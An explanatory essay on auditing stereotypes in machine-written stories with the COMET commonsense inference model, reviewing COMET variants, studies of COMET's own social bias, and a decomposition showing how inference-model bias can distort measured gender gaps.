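Huang and colleagues don't report having readers check COMET's inferences against the stories. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz say they did not evaluate whether the inferred attributes captured how a story portrayed its protagonist. They also had not tested their coreference model on stories of this kind. Both audits therefore found differences in COMET's output, and whether readers would draw the same inferences is an open question.

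There are also very few such audits. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) cite only these two as earlier work that used COMET to study implicit character portrayal. They also ran the 2021 method on 2,000 stories by GPT and Claude models, with the characters' genders removed, but to measure its accuracy rather than to look for stereotypes. More recent audits of machine-written fiction, such as *Neutrality Bites* (2026) on animal stories and *Once Upon a Bias* on children's stories, use other methods.

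No published COMET audit appears to cover stereotypes in stories by any model newer than GPT-3.5. The two existing audits compare only women and men. Huang and colleagues left stereotypes about race, religion and occupation to future work, and nobody seems to have used COMET to look for them in machine-written stories since.

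## Do the inferences fit the text they are drawn from?

A difference between groups in COMET's inferences is evidence about the stories only if the inferences are true of the stories. COMET can draw wrong inferences about a story because it receives each sentence without the rest of the story, because many sentences describe several events, or because the story comes from a culture that its training data hardly cover. Researchers have built a modified COMET for each of these problems. Vered Shwartz, who co-wrote Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2's stories, also co-wrote the papers on all three models.

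### Sentences without their story

Given only the sentence "Ella walked around the property", COMET generates motives such as getting exercise or admiring the view. But the story is about a high water bill, so Ella is probably looking for a leak. In a milder case from the spaghetti story, COMET infers from the sentence where Tina cooks for her boyfriend that she feels hungry, although she is proud in the next sentence.

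The Ella example comes from *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (2021), in which Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues presented PARA-COMET. This model takes the whole story as input, followed by two tokens that indicate the sentence and the relation.

Gabriel and colleagues generated their training data automatically because paying people to write inferences for whole stories would have been expensive. They had COMET generate ten candidate inferences for each sentence and relation in stories from ROCStories, the collection that Huang and colleagues used. For a second version of the model, they took the candidates from ATOMIC entries with similar wording. They then inserted each candidate into its story, as in "PersonX wanted to find a leak", and used a language model's cross-entropy to measure how well it fitted. Cross-entropy is the same kind of negative logarithm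 that COMET's training minimises, but here it was averaged over all the tokens of the story with the candidate inserted. A lower value means a better fit. They used the story only up to the sentence in question for motives and traits, but all five sentences for effects.

They fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2 on the best-fitting candidates. Some versions also have a memory that stores inferences about other sentences so that the model can use them.

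Crowdworkers tested the GPT-2 versions by judging 336 inferences from 56 stories. They saw each inference with its full story and rated it from 1 ("doesn't make sense") to 5 ("obviously true"), with 3 for "plausible".

| Model | Rated plausible or true (%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, greedy decoding | 49.4 | 2.57 |
| COMET, beam of ten | 63.7 | 2.93 |
| PARA-COMET, candidates from ATOMIC | 68.5 | 3.21 |
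| The same with memory | 66.7 | 3.05 |
| PARA-COMET, candidates from COMET | 74.4 | 3.44 |
| The same with memory | 77.4 | 3.42 |

The best version of PARA-COMET leads COMET by 14 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance even in this small sample. The three-point gain from adding memory could easily be due to chance.

COMET's own result matters more to an auditor. Even with the better decoding method, over a third of its inferences did not fit the story. Greedy decoding, which had produced the 77.5% acceptance rate for isolated events, did worse. Only 3% of the phrases it generated were absent from ATOMIC, so they may have been too generic to fit a particular story.

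These stories are also short, simple and similar to COMET's training data. Gabriel and colleagues ran a smaller test on 111 cases from personal blogs and judged 48% of COMET's inferences true or plausible, compared with 70% of PARA-COMET's. For a post about a radio station whose staff quickly replaced a router and modem destroyed by lightning, COMET generated the inference that the person wanted "to be a good cook".

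PARA-COMET reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. An automatic check found inferences that contradicted the story in 46% to 49% of stories for COMET and 41% to 47% for the versions of PARA-COMET. The way PARA-COMET's training data were made may be part of the reason. *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) points out that the candidate inferences came from single sentences. The filter could remove those that didn't fit the story, but it couldn't add inferences that only the rest of the story suggests. When people checked a sample of the filtered candidates using a strict standard, they accepted 34%.

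An auditor could also keep the original COMET and filter its output. In *ComFact*, Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected judgments for training such a filter. They used software to match statements from ATOMIC 2020 to sentences in stories and conversations, and asked pairs of workers whether each statement was relevant. In one conversation, a man says that he drinks at bars because he meets women there. The software retrieved the statement that someone who likes to drink is "thirsty", and the workers judged it irrelevant.

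For ROCStories, the workers found 55% of the statements irrelevant and 31% relevant at least sometimes, and disagreed about the rest. So an inference can be reasonable in general and still have nothing to do with the story. The 55% isn't COMET's error rate, though, because the statements came from a search rather than from COMET. In 77% of the relevant cases, the workers could see the connection from the sentence alone, and in the others they needed the sentences around it.

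A classifier trained on these judgments agreed with them about 88% of the time on ROCStories, compared with 96% for people. When Gao and colleagues used such a classifier to filter COMET's inferences for a chatbot, the chatbot's replies improved on most measures.

However, more context has a drawback for audits. Even after anonymisation, a whole story contains more clues to the protagonist's gender than a single sentence, so a model given the whole story has more opportunity to apply its own gender stereotypes.

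### Sentences with several events

Ordinary sentences often describe several events, unlike the event phrases in ATOMIC. In *COMET-M*, Ravi, Ng and Shwartz give the example of the headline "Stevie wonder announces he'll be having kidney surgery during London Concert". The announcement happens at the concert and the surgery happens later, but COMET mixes them up and infers that he has to cancel the concert. It also generates "he goes to the hospital" as happening both before and after.

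Such mistakes could make an audit attribute one character's behaviour to another. The spaghetti story ends with Tina touched that her boyfriend pretended to like the food. If COMET generated "dishonest" for the person in that sentence, the audit would count it as a trait of Tina's, although her boyfriend is the one who pretended. The problem is probably worse in the GPT-3.5 and Reddit stories, whose sentences don't have the 70-character limit of ROCStories.

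COMET-M generates separate inferences for each event in a sentence. The user marks one verb, and the model generates inferences about that event in the context of the whole sentence. In a sentence where Stevie Wonder announces that he will be having surgery, marking "announces" produces the inference that he thanks the fans for their support, and marking "having" produces the inference that he recovers.

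Ravi, Ng and Shwartz had Mechanical Turk workers write 35,418 inferences about 1,600 events in sentences from news articles, dialogues, chat summaries, plot summaries and Reddit posts. They used 60% of these inferences to train the 2020 version of COMET further. Three workers then rated the inferences for 100 events that the model had not been trained on.

| Rating (% of inferences) | COMET | COMET-M |
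|---|---|---|
| Always likely in this context | 44 | 69 |
| Never likely | 26 | 7 |
| Highly specific to the marked event | 26 | 62 |
| Relevant to the sentence | 63 | 81 |

The gain depends on the human-written answers. Inferences from a version trained on ChatGPT's answers were just as relevant (81%), but only 43% were always likely and 23% were highly specific. Another version, trained on COMET's inferences for automatically split sentences, kept the events separate but missed the context. For example, it inferred that people preparing for a bungee jump were getting ready for a race.

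COMET-M can't simply replace COMET in an audit. Its training data cover six relations, such as what causes an event, what might prevent it and what happens next. None is about a person's traits or feelings, and the closest to a motive is the general relation for causes. Because the model started from COMET, it may still be able to generate xAttr inferences, but the ratings don't cover them.

### Stories from other cultures

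Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) report in *GD-COMET* that the workers who wrote ATOMIC were North American. Sap and colleagues compare the workers' pay with the federal minimum wage, which suggests that they had American workers in mind. Inferences that seemed obvious to these workers may not seem so to people elsewhere.

Bhatia and Shwartz give the example "PersonX eats a dutch baby". A dutch baby is a large baked pancake, but COMET's inferences fit the literal meaning of the phrase. They included that PersonX wants "to throw up" or "wash the baby", and that others see PersonX as "disgusting" and "mean". An audit would score these descriptions as character traits. Many Americans know the dish, so the error may reflect a gap in COMET's vocabulary more than a cultural bias.

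In *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) asked people in the United States and India about rituals, including weddings, using questions modelled on ATOMIC's. The American participants expected a bride to be busy with planning and dresses. The Indian participants mentioned cultural customs and said that she might have to get to know the groom's family, and possibly the groom. These answers show that an inference about a bride's motives can be right in one country and wrong in another, although a pilot study with 77 responses about six rituals can't show how common each view is.

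To broaden COMET's knowledge, Bhatia and Shwartz started with BART, the language model behind the 2020 version. They first trained it on 770,000 statements from CANDLE, a web-extracted collection of English statements about 386 cultures. This step used the same tasks as BART's original training, such as filling in missing words and reordering shuffled sentences. They then trained the model on ATOMIC 2020 as before and called the result GD-COMET, for "geo-diverse". For the dutch baby, GD-COMET generated that PersonX wants "to have a snack", and it no longer listed "disgusting" or "mean" among the traits.

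CANDLE's statements are about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions, so GD-COMET still learned to describe a person's character mostly from the ATOMIC workers.

Ten graduate students, two from each of five countries, rated both models' inferences from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). "Relevance" means that an inference is accurate and reflects the culture's customs and values, and "stereotype avoidance" means that it doesn't perpetuate stereotypes about the culture.

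| Country | Relevance: COMET | Relevance: GD-COMET | Stereotype avoidance: COMET | Stereotype avoidance: GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.32 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| South Korea | 1.93 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| Iran | 2.09 | 2.27 | 2.31 | 2.38 |
| Indonesia | 2.28 | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.46 |
| Average | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.13 | 2.24 |

GD-COMET's inferences were more relevant than COMET's for all five countries, but the evidence that they avoid stereotypes better is much weaker. Bhatia and Shwartz write that GD-COMET "consistently outperforms" COMET, yet it scores slightly lower on stereotype avoidance for Nigeria. When India is excluded, its average gain on that measure is only 0.04. Differences this small mean little with two raters and 20 test sentences per country.

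The sentences used to test GD-COMET followed templates such as "PersonX eats [concept] in [country]", so they were quite unlike stories. The raters looked for stereotypes about their own culture, not about women and men. GD-COMET may suit stories set outside North America better than COMET does, but this test doesn't show that it is less biased about gender.

A second test, on 886 questions about scenes from films and television, supports the finding on relevance. A model that used COMET's inferences answered 59.6% correctly, and one that used GD-COMET's answered 63.5%. In one scene from South Korea, GD-COMET correctly generated the inference that a bow was an apology.

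Newer language models can generate cultural inferences without this kind of training. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Two people from each country judged between 81% and 97% of the English statements correct. Statements in the local languages were usually worse. The five relations they used cover actions and effects but not traits or motives, so this collection can't replace ATOMIC in an audit either.

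### How errors affect a group gap

If COMET's errors are equally common and similar for women and men, they usually shrink the measured gap between the groups, because the wrong inferences have about the same average score for both and dilute any real difference. An auditor might therefore conclude that errors only lead the audit to understate the gap.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call this a widespread misconception. The belief is correct for random errors in simple comparisons, but in a logistic regression, such as the one in the film study, even random errors can exaggerate an effect. Errors that are more common for one group can bias the result in any direction and can create a gap where none exists.

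TeBlunthuis and colleagues use the example of Perspective, a program that detects toxic comments. It agreed with human labels for 92% of comments on news sites, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. When they used Perspective's labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but they found no such relationship with the human labels.

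Something similar could happen with COMET. Suppose women cook more often than men in a set of stories, and COMET tends to generate "hungry" for anyone who cooks, as it did for Tina. The audit would then find that women are hungrier, when the stories only show them cooking more. Neither audit of machine-written stories checked whether COMET's errors were more common for one gender.

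## How stereotyped is COMET itself?

COMET often generates stereotyped inferences when its input names a social group, especially a religion, a nationality or a social class. The measured differences between its inferences for women and men are small and depend on the version of the model. Only one of the studies below tested the social version from 2019, which Huang and colleagues used to audit GPT-2's stories, and every input in that study named a group.

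### The ConceptNet version

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested the 2019 version of COMET that was trained on ConceptNet. They first compared ConceptNet with GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. The title refers to a ConceptNet entry that links lawyers to dishonesty.

They listed 329 words for social groups in four categories: origin (such as "British"), religion, gender and profession. They found over 100,000 ConceptNet statements and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that contained these words, and ran two classifiers on them. One measured sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), and the other measured regard (whether a sentence presents the group positively, negatively or neutrally).

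Mehrabi and colleagues hid the group word from both classifiers because the word itself can change the label. Lee and Kim (2024) give an example in *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms*. Their classifier labelled "Sweden causes war" negative but "Iraq causes war" neutral, though people considered both negative.

The study has two main measures. Overgeneralisation is the percentage of statements about a group that are negative (prejudice) or positive (favouritism). If *S*ₜ is the set of statements about group *t*, and *S*ₜ⁻ contains the negative ones, the score for prejudice is

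$$O^-(t) = 100 \times \frac{|S_t^-|}{|S_t|}$$

The score for favouritism, *O*⁺, uses the positive statements instead. Disparity is the variance of such a score across all *m* groups:

$$D_O^- = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(O^-(t_j) - \overline{O^-}\right)^2$$

where the bar denotes the average over the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5%, 10% and 30% of the statements about three religions are negative. The average is 15%, and the disparity is (100 + 25 + 225) / 3, or about 117. Its square root, about 11 percentage points, is the standard deviation. Mehrabi and colleagues also calculated the variance in the number of statements per group, since a collection can neglect a group as well as insult it.

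"Overgeneralisation" is a strong name for the first measure, which counts every positive or negative statement, whether or not it is a stereotype. For example, COMET's inference that a doctor can save a life would probably count as favouritism.

Of the ConceptNet statements, 4.5% were positive or negative in sentiment and 3.4% in regard, compared with 36.5% and 38.6% of the GenericsKB statements. ConceptNet's averages are low, but the groups differed widely, and 17% of the statements about one group had negative regard. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in such collections, reports that ConceptNet favoured chief executives, nurses and physicians, and disfavoured politicians, prisoners and several words related to Islam. There was no significant difference for gender.

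To test COMET, Mehrabi and colleagues entered each group word with each of the 34 ConceptNet relations and kept ten phrases per relation, which gave 112,000 statements. They also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate about 1,000 statements, made from the top three phrases for what a group is capable of, what it causes and what properties it has. The table shows the percentage of statements that were positive or negative and the percentage that workers considered valid common sense. The first figure is calculated from the published percentage of neutral statements.

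| Category | Polarised: sentiment | Polarised: regard | Polarised: workers | Valid: workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 35.5 | 20.4 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Religion | 41.4 | 31.2 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Gender | 40.8 | 23.9 | 43.6 | 63.9 |
| Profession | 38.4 | 21.1 | 43.0 | 72.7 |

Religion had the highest percentage on all three measures of polarisation. On average, about 25% of the statements about a religious group had negative regard, so most of the polarised ones were unfavourable. COMET generated statements that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. The neutral share also varied more across religious groups, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, than across gender groups, where it was about 4. The gender figures combine words for women and men, so they don't show which COMET described less favourably.

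COMET's statements were polarised more often than those in its training data, ConceptNet (21.8% by regard, compared with 3.4%), but the difference may not be entirely due to COMET amplifying ConceptNet's prejudices. ConceptNet has many statements for some relations and few for others, whereas COMET had to produce ten phrases for every relation, including relations that make little sense for a group of people. The workers considered only 56% of the statements they saw valid, so many of the polarised ones may be nonsense rather than widespread stereotypes.

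The classifiers are another weakness. On the two collections, their labels matched the workers' 61% to 83% of the time. When the regard classifier labelled a ConceptNet statement negative, the workers agreed only 34% of the time. On COMET's output, the regard classifier matched the workers 71.6% of the time and the sentiment classifier only 59.2%. Since the workers rated 55.8% of COMET's statements neutral, a program that labelled everything neutral would have done almost as well as the sentiment classifier. The finding about religion is more reliable than the exact percentages because the workers' ratings also support it.

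This is still weak evidence about how COMET would behave in a story audit, because giving it only a word such as "lawyer" and asking what lawyers are like invites a generalisation about the group.

### Where the bias comes from

COMET could learn a prejudice from its commonsense training data or from the language model it is built on. To separate the two, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues trained COMET using combinations of three language models and two commonsense collections (*Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, 2022). They again measured sentiment and regard, and also looked for unusual keywords and compared types of relation.

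The larger language models tended to produce more nuanced biases, but in some categories, such as the usefulness of religions, they were more biased than the smaller ones. Melotte and colleagues attribute this to the greater knowledge that larger models acquire before they are trained on any commonsense data. If so, cleaning up ATOMIC or ConceptNet can remove only part of the problem. When Mehrabi and colleagues retrained COMET on neutral statements alone, its output became only slightly more neutral, which fits this explanation.

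Bias test results for one COMET model may not apply to another, even if both were trained on the same data. The 2019 and 2020 versions started from different language models, so each needs its own test.

### The ATOMIC version from 2019

Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, tested the unmodified 2019 ATOMIC version of COMET. They also tested two GPT-2 models they had trained to write a sentence that might be true given another.

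They wrote 102 short situations and inserted 71 labels for social groups into them, as in "A Cuban person needs help". The groups covered gender, race, nationality, religion, politics and socioeconomic status. Some situations were everyday, such as holding a cup. Others, such as holding a knife, were neutral but left room for a stereotype, since the person could be cooking or attacking someone. They requested xAttr, xWant and xEffect inferences from COMET.

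The three models generated about 130,000 inferences, and the four researchers judged 1,281 of them by hand. They first discarded inferences that were ungrammatical, implausible or added nothing to the input, which removed 8.1% of COMET's. Of the rest, about 28% contained a stereotype that the annotator knew, and about 59% were negative. These percentages were similar for all three models.

The table gives some of COMET's inferences from the information that a person has a child.

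| Person in the input | COMET's inference |
|---|---|
| A woman | others want to get a new baby |
| A man | is seen as responsible |
| A Latina person | is seen as caring |
| A Hispanic person | is seen as untrustworthy |
| A Mormon person | is seen as a sinner |
| A formerly incarcerated person | gets arrested |

Some of these, such as the last one, seem to come from the group label alone, because having a child is no reason to be arrested. Across the three models, the annotators thought about 29% of inferences drew on the person's identity. The share was highest for socioeconomic status (39%) and religion (33%) and lowest for gender (19%). For "woman" and "man", they judged that every inference was based at least partly on the situation.

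Stereotypes were also less common for gender than for class, politics or nationality. The annotators found them in fewer than 10% of the inferences about "a woman", but in 67% of those about "a poor person". The wording of the label mattered too, as the figure for "cis woman" was 33%. Each percentage is based on only about 20 inferences, pooled from three models, so a difference between two groups could easily be due to chance.

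The 28% is uncertain as well, because the annotators often disagreed about what counts as a stereotype. Two randomly chosen annotators gave the same answer 61% of the time, but they would have agreed more than half the time even if each had answered "no" to 72% of the inferences at random. The four annotators never all agreed on this question. For example, some recognised a stereotype about Latin American fertility in the inference that a Latin American person who has a child then gets pregnant, while others didn't know of the stereotype.

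COMET generated the same inference for Jamaican people, Russian people and the bourgeoisie. Sotnikova and colleagues argue that an inference can harm one group even if a model generates it for every group, because the history behind it differs from group to group. That is a good reason to keep such an inference out of a chatbot. But what matters in an audit is a gap between groups, and an inference that COMET draws equally often about everyone can't create one. Sotnikova and colleagues didn't include an unlabelled "PersonX" for comparison, so their figures don't show how many of the stereotyped inferences would have appeared without the group label.

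### The 2020 version

*Commonsense or Stereotype*, a student course report by Huo, Yu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, is the most direct test of gender bias in COMET. They changed the name in otherwise identical sentences and compared the 2020 model's inferences. They note in their slides that Huang and colleagues had used COMET to find gender bias without evaluating COMET's own bias.

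The students took 400 events, such as "argued with the designer", from WinoBias, a test of whether coreference models rely on gender stereotypes about occupations. They paired each event with a random female name and a random male name, drawn from lists of 100 common American names for each gender. For comparison, they used unisex names suggested by GPT-4o and the placeholder "PersonX".

They paired each sentence with 51 relations and collected one inference per pair, which gave 20,400 inferences per group. They did this for two versions of the 2020 model, one built on BART and one on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model that generated the stories in the 2021 audit. A sentiment classifier then scored each inference. The table shows the classifier's average confidence that an inference was positive or negative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

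| Name in the input | BART: positive | BART: negative | GPT-2 XL: positive | GPT-2 XL: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.102 |
| Male | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.152 | 0.102 |
| Unisex | 0.118 | 0.068 | 0.139 | 0.107 |
| PersonX | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.079 |

With BART, inferences about men were both slightly more positive and slightly more negative than those about women. Both differences were statistically significant, but with this many inferences, even tiny differences can be significant. If the students used an ordinary two-sample test, the gap in positive sentiment is about 0.03 standard deviations for BART and about 0.11 for GPT-2 XL, both of which are small.

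With BART, unisex names had a lower positive score than either female or male names. Switching from either gendered list to the unisex list changed the score more than switching between female and male names did. Using "PersonX" instead of a name changed it even more, and in opposite directions for the two models.

Huo and colleagues also counted words with LIWC. The table shows which of the categories they considered relevant to bias differed significantly between female and male names.

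| Model | More common with female names | More common with male names |
|---|---|---|
| BART | family, swearing | friends, anger |
| GPT-2 XL | anger, home, morality, politeness | power, reward, fulfilment, money, helping others, lack |

Some of these results match common stereotypes, such as family and home for women and power and money for men, but others go against them. BART's inferences contained more swearing for women, and GPT-2 XL's contained more words about helping others for men. Anger is the only category in both rows, and the two models link it to opposite genders. If the stereotypes came mainly from ATOMIC 2020, which both models were trained on, the two rows should be more alike. The difference suggests that the underlying language model matters, as Melotte and colleagues found, or that several of the results are due to chance.

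These differences could well be due to chance, because LIWC has over 100 categories and the report mentions no correction for multiple tests. If the students tested 100 categories, a correction like the one in the film study would eliminate all four differences found for BART and leave four of the ten found for GPT-2 XL: fulfilment, reward, money and home.

The design has other weaknesses:

- **Repeated events.** The 20,400 inferences for each gender come from only 400 sentences. If COMET misreads a sentence, the mistake may appear in many of its 51 inferences. Tests that treat these as independent can make a difference look more certain than it is.
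- **Random names.** Each event has one female and one male name, and two names can differ in more than gender. One may be more common, older or associated with a celebrity. The students didn't compare pairs of female names, which would have shown how much inferences vary when gender stays the same.
- **Names in the output.** "Grace" was among the words most typical of BART's inferences about women. This could be a trait, but Grace is also a common name, and the model may simply have repeated it.
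- **Irrelevant relations.** The 2020 model has 23 relations, not 51, so over half of the inferences seem to come from relations on which it wasn't trained. Only nine of the 51 are the social relations relevant to an audit, and the students didn't report results for each relation. A strong bias in xAttr could disappear in the average.

Because the students assigned names at random, women didn't systematically get different events from men, so different activities can't explain the results. The report is reasonable evidence that names have some effect on COMET's inferences, but poor evidence of how large that effect is for character traits.

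### Names in a related model

A much larger experiment with names found clearer stereotypes, although it didn't test COMET. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of Google's language model BERT that answers multiple-choice questions about social situations. The questions come from Social IQa, a set of about 37,000 that Sap and others based on events in ATOMIC.

Most bias tests look for stereotypes that the researchers listed beforehand. An and colleagues wanted to find stereotypes in BERT that they hadn't thought of. They took questions such as "How would you describe [NAME]?" and used another language model to turn the right answer into many wrong ones by replacing up to three words. They then inserted different names and recorded which wrong answers BERT chose. If BERT chooses answers containing "violent" more often for Black women's names than for white women's names,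 it associates the word more with Black women's names.

A word's success rate is the share of wrong answers containing it that BERT chooses over the right one. An and colleagues averaged this rate over the names in each group, then calculated the relative difference between two groups by dividing the difference between their averages by the mean of the two. For example, with invented numbers, if the success rate of "violent" is 51% for one group and 49% for the other, the relative difference is 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04.

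The researchers used 220 names, 50 situations and 19.2 million questions. The relative difference between Black and white women's names was 0.039 for "violent". "Outgoing" and "funny" worked better for white women's names, by 0.040 and 0.035. The differences were larger in one situation that the researchers examined separately, where "vicious" and "brutal" worked better for Black women's names and "educated" and "caring" worked better for white women's names.

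These differences are small but formed a consistent pattern across many words. A clustering program using only the success rates could separate white women's names from white men's with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was only 58% for Black women's and men's names and 52% for Asian names. A gender test that uses mostly white names, as a list of the most common American names probably would, may therefore misrepresent how a model treats women and men of other races.

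An and colleagues compared their results with a survey in which Americans rated how society sees different groups, on scales such as cold to warm. For most traits, the model ranked the groups in the same order as the participants did. One exception was power, which the model associated more with Black women than with white women, whereas the participants said the opposite.

The associations also remained after An and colleagues applied a method intended to reduce racial bias. The relative difference for "violent" was then 0.041, about the same as before.

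COMET learned from the same kind of data as this BERT model, so it could have similar associations with names. But COMET writes its own answers, while BERT chose from three. A slight preference for "violent" can change BERT's choice when two answers are close, whereas COMET would write the word only if it were among the most probable continuations. BERT also answered only 60.5% of the original questions correctly, so it was fairly easy to lead to a wrong answer.

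### Does this apply when the audit hides gender?

All these studies put a group label or a name in the input, but Huang and colleagues' audit removes names and pronouns first. If the removal works, the name effects in the student report and in *SODAPOP* are a concern mainly for audits that skip this step.

COMET may treat the placeholder "PersonX" slightly more like a man, though. In both versions of the 2020 model, the inferences for "PersonX" were more similar to those for male names than to those for female names. The students report only the test statistics, which imply a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations for BART and 0.05 for GPT-2 XL. Such a bias would affect female and male characters alike, so it wouldn't create a gap between identical sentences.

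Anonymisation also leaves many group words in the text. A character can still be described as a nurse, an immigrant or a Muslim after the program has replaced her name and pronouns. The findings of Mehrabi et al. and Sotnikova et al. are especially relevant here, because these words can affect COMET's inferences in an audit much as they did in the tests. The findings would be even more relevant to an audit of religion or nationality, where stories often label the group explicitly and removing the label could make the sentence hard to understand.

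However, none of the studies tests how COMET describes activities that are more common among one gender, which is the bias that matters most once gender is hidden. COMET might generate "caring" for anyone who looks after a child and "strong" for anyone who repairs a car. These inferences could reflect stereotypes about mothers and mechanics even though the input mentions neither women nor men. Swapping names can't reveal this because the activity stays the same.

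## How can bias in the inference model distort the measured bias?

For example, the women in a set of stories might cook more often than the men. If COMET infers that cooks are "caring" more often than readers would, the audit overstates how much more caring the women seem. COMET may also respond differently to the same event for women and men if the text contains names or other clues to gender. Removing those clues helps with this second problem but not the first.

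### Splitting the gap

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa solved a similar problem in 1955. One population can have a higher death rate than another because it has more old people, or because people of the same age die more often. Kitagawa's formula separates the two causes. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working without knowledge of Kitagawa's formula, published regression methods that split wage gaps in much the same way. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's formula is a special case of the regression method when the outcome is yes-or-no and the explanatory variables are categories. COMET's inferences fit this case because whether it infers "caring" is a yes-or-no outcome, and the type of event, such as cooking or repair, is a category.

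For an audit, let *p*<sub>g</sub>(*e*) be the share of event *e* among all events involving characters of group *g*. Let *q*<sub>g</sub>(*e*) be the chance that the inference model infers a particular trait from that event. With W for women and M for men, the group gap is

$$G = \sum_e p_W(e)\,q_W(e) - \sum_e p_M(e)\,q_M(e)$$

and it splits into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_e \big(p_W(e)-p_M(e)\big)\,\frac{q_W(e)+q_M(e)}{2}}_{\text{different events}} + \underbrace{\sum_e \frac{p_W(e)+p_M(e)}{2}\,\big(q_W(e)-q_M(e)\big)}_{\text{different readings}}$$

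The parts add up exactly because (*a* − *b*)(*c* + *d*)/2 + (*a* + *b*)(*c* − *d*)/2 = *ac* − *bd*. The events part is the difference in what women and men do, weighted by how often the model infers the trait from each event. The readings part is the difference in what the model infers about women and men from the same event.

The formula also works for scores such as power or valence if *q* is the average score of the inferences from an event. It doesn't apply exactly to Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2's stories because that audit compared medians, but the same influences affect a median.

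*Content vs. Form* (2026) uses a similar split to study why students from richer and poorer backgrounds get different marks for their writing. It separates differences in the essays' content and style from differences between graders who read the same essays. In an audit, COMET is the grader, and the part of the gap that comes from its readings shows whether it applies a different standard to each gender.

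### A worked example

Suppose the stories contain only two kinds of event. Women cook in 60% of their events and repair something in 40%, and for men the percentages are reversed. The model infers "caring" from 50% of cooking events and 10% of repair events, whatever the character's gender. It therefore infers "caring" at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 for women and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 for men, a gap of 0.08.

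Readers infer "caring" from 30% of cooking events and 20% of repair events, so their rate of "caring" inferences is 0.26 for women and 0.24 for men. This gap of 0.02 is a quarter of the inference model's gap of 0.08. The other 0.06 is contamination from the inference model, even though it treats women and men identically.

The table adds two models whose inferences depend on the character's gender. For each kind of event, one infers "caring" 5 percentage points more often when the character is a woman, and the other infers it 8 points less often.

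| | Women | Men | Gap | Events part | Readings part | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | – |
| Model without gender bias | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Model that adds 0.05 for women | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Model that subtracts 0.08 for women | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

In the last row, the gap disappears although women still cook more than men and readers still find them slightly more caring. A null result can therefore mean that two biases have cancelled out. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a real case in which classifier errors hid a relationship. When they used labels from Perspective, a toxicity classifier, instead of human labels, a direct link between a comment's likes and whether it disclosed an identity was no longer clear. The correlation between the classifier's errors and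 identity disclosure was only 0.12.

With two kinds of event and no gender bias in the model, the measured gap is the difference in how often women and men cook, multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the model infers "caring" from cooking and from repair. Here that is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The model's overall rate of inferring "caring" is a poor guide to how sharply it distinguishes the two activities. A model with rates of 45% for cooking and 5% for repair would infer "caring" as often as readers do overall, but would still measure a gap of 0.08. A model with rates of 50% and 40% would infer it far too often but measure the correct gap of 0.02.

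The formula also suggests that a comparison between two gaps is more robust than the size of either one. Suppose that in human-written stories, women cook in 55% of events and men in 45%. The model without gender bias would measure a gap of 0.04 in these stories and 0.08 in the machine-written ones, while readers would have gaps of 0.01 and 0.02. The gap doubles in the machine-written stories by either measure, though the model exaggerates its size. With many kinds of event, the two ratios may differ, because the model may exaggerate some contrasts and understate others. Even so, the finding that GPT-2 widened the appearance gap in human stories depends less on COMET's accuracy than the size of either gap does.

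### What removing names can and can't do

If anonymisation works perfectly, COMET generates the same inferences for identical sentences, so the readings part is zero when each distinct sentence counts as its own event. That part may not be zero if an auditor groups sentences into broad categories such as "cooking". Women's cooking sentences might be about feeding a child and men's about winning a barbecue contest. COMET could infer "caring" more often from the women's sentences even though anonymisation has removed gender. That difference comes from the stories, but the formula would count it in the readings part.

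Wage studies have the same problem. Oaxaca estimated discrimination as the part of the wage gap that workers' characteristics didn't explain, but that part can also include the effects of differences that the data don't record.

Huang and colleagues used a simple classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from an anonymised sentence, and it was right 57% of the time. They then trained a version of BERT on all of COMET's inferences about a story, and it was right 68.15% of the time. They considered this evidence of significant implicit bias in GPT-2's stories.

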